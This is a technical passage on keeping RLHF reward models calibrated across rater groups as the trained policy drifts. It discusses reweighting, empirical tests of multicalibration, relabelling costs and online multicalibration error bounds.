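Reweighting also can't provide information about responses that nobody rated. Ackermann and colleagues note that it requires every response the new policy can give to have been possible under the old one. Language models meet this condition because they give every response a probability above zero, but a limited dataset will not contain most of those responses. The 26,876 PRISM pairs used in *PEBS* contain at most 53,752 responses. A dataset of that size has about a 5% chance of including a kind of response that occurs once in a million responses, and about a 0.5% chance of including a judgement of it by someone from a group with a mass of 0.1.

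For example, training might lead a chatbot to invent comforting Bible verses for bereaved users. If no rater had seen an invented verse, the comparisons would contain no direct evidence of how religious raters judge one. The reward model would have to extrapolate from genuine verses, and multicalibration on the old data would not show whether the extrapolation was correct.

### Evidence from new populations

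Kim and colleagues tested their theory by predicting deaths within 15 years. They trained a random forest on 20,050 people from one US health survey and applied it to another with a different mix of people, where mortality was 17.6%, compared with 27.7% in the first. The forest's average prediction was off by 1.1 percentage points, and correcting it with a multicalibration algorithm reduced the error to 0.5. Reweighting the first survey to resemble the second left an error of 2.4 points, even though that method used information about the new population. The multicalibration correction reduced the error for people aged 18 to 24 from 6.0 points to 1.8, but increased it for those aged 75 and over from 0.5 to 2.2.

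The second test was to predict who had voted, with the differences between two sets of survey respondents exaggerated. A model corrected with decision trees performed well when the difference between the populations was also generated by a decision tree, but made considerable errors when it was generated by a logistic formula. This fits the theory, which guarantees little when the list doesn't match the difference between the populations.

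Ye and Li show that if no listed weighting matches the change exactly, the limit on the new error grows with the distance between the true weighting and the closest listed one. If a listed weighting does match, the limit is the old error divided by that weighting's average value. A group is also a weighting, so the same rule covers small groups and new responses. For best-of-16 responses judged by a tenth of raters, the average value is 0.1/16, or 1/160, so the limit is again 0.16.

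Their simulations tested groups and reweighted populations that nobody had specified in advance. Correcting the model with decision trees substantially reduced its bias and squared error, while constant or linear corrections helped little. They recommend corrections that reflect the likely changes, or trees when little is known about those changes. But the simulated changes didn't depend on the model's mistakes, so policy training could be a harder test.

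In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured calibration during policy training. They trained a small language model to solve maths problems, using a judge that estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They had calibrated the judge on 1,024 answers from other models. Over the 25,600 answers the policy wrote during training, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, about half that of a more conventional judge built on the same language model. They found no sign that the policy was learning to exploit the calibrated judge.

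The judge did worse in a separate run on 1,758 problems that the starting model usually failed. It gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. Hard problems are a group in the sense used here, so this shows how good overall calibration can hide a group's error. The experiment lasted only 100 training steps and concerned correct answers rather than preferences, so it is only mildly reassuring about groups of raters.

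### Collecting new labels as the policy changes

The most direct remedy is to have raters compare the current policy's responses, correct the reward model, and continue training. New labels reset every weight to 1. Suppose a developer trains in four stages and no response's weight grows by more than a factor of 16 in any stage. Without new labels, a weight could reach 16⁴, or 65,536, relative to the original data, which would make the original guarantee useless. With new labels before each stage and a multicalibration error of 0.001 each time, the error inside a group with a mass of 0.1 stays within 0.16 for comparisons with an ordinary response from the start of the stage. However, the developer has to pay for four large datasets.

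Ackermann and colleagues avoid this expense by retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble the new policy's responses. Their method outperformed standard methods on a summarization task and a chatbot task. However, their upper bound on the reward model's error also grows in proportion to the largest weight. Raising the weights to a power below 1 makes the estimates less noisy but introduces bias. The method therefore suits modest changes in the policy better than large ones.

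### Multicalibration during training

Online multicalibration offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the weights. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* as a series of rounds. In each round, a case arrives, the model predicts the outcome, and then the true outcome appears. For policy training, a case would be a prompt, two responses from the current policy and a rater's attributes, and the outcome would be the rater's choice.

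The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the cases after seeing all the earlier predictions. It therefore covers a policy that keeps shifting toward whatever the reward model overrates. After *T* rounds, the total error is

max over groups *g* of Σ_*v* |Σ_{*t*: *p*_*t* = *v*} *g*(*x*_*t*)(*p*_*t* − *y*_*t*)|

where *x*_*t*, *p*_*t* and *y*_*t* are the case, prediction and outcome in round *t*. The best algorithms keep this to about *T*^(2/3), multiplied by the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups. The average error per round is then about 1/*T*^(1/3), so reaching an average of *e* takes about 1/*e*³ rounds, as in the hardest case with a fixed population.

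*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (January 2026) proves that no algorithm can do substantially better in general. In its hard case, the model is given the true probability of each outcome. Even if it predicts that probability, chance will make outcomes differ from predictions, and the model might lower its measured error by adjusting later predictions to offset earlier differences. The proof prevents this by using three groups: cases where the prediction is well above the true probability, well below it, or close to it. Adjusted predictions create errors in one of the first two groups, while predicting the true probability leaves the errors due to chance in the third.

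Those groups depend on the model's predictions. For groups defined only by the rater and the text, the same limit applies when the list of groups grows slowly with *T*. With a small, fixed number of such groups, the problem is at most a constant factor harder than ordinary online calibration, because the developer can run a separate algorithm for each combination of groups.

This difference matters greatly for small groups. Suppose the developer wants an average calibration error of 0.05 inside a group. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the requirements are:

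| Group mass | Total comparisons, long list | Comparisons from this group, long list | Comparisons from this group, separate algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 million | 800,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 8 billion | 80 million | 8,000 |

With a long list, a group a tenth the size has to supply 100 times as many comparisons. A group that makes up 10% of the PRISM sample has about 139 people, and each would have to make roughly 5,800 comparisons. A separate algorithm would need only about 58 from each person, but it would guarantee calibration only for the group as a whole, not for its members' judgements on particular topics. In either case, raters must judge responses from the current policy, so the developer can't collect all the labels before training starts.

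Errors can also cancel over time. If the reward model underrates responses early in training and overrates them later, its average at a given prediction may still be right. The developer can prevent this by listing each stage of training as a group, but each stage contains only a fraction of the comparisons. The guarantee covers only predictions that raters have checked, so if the developer stops collecting labels and keeps training the policy, the guarantee doesn't apply to the new responses.
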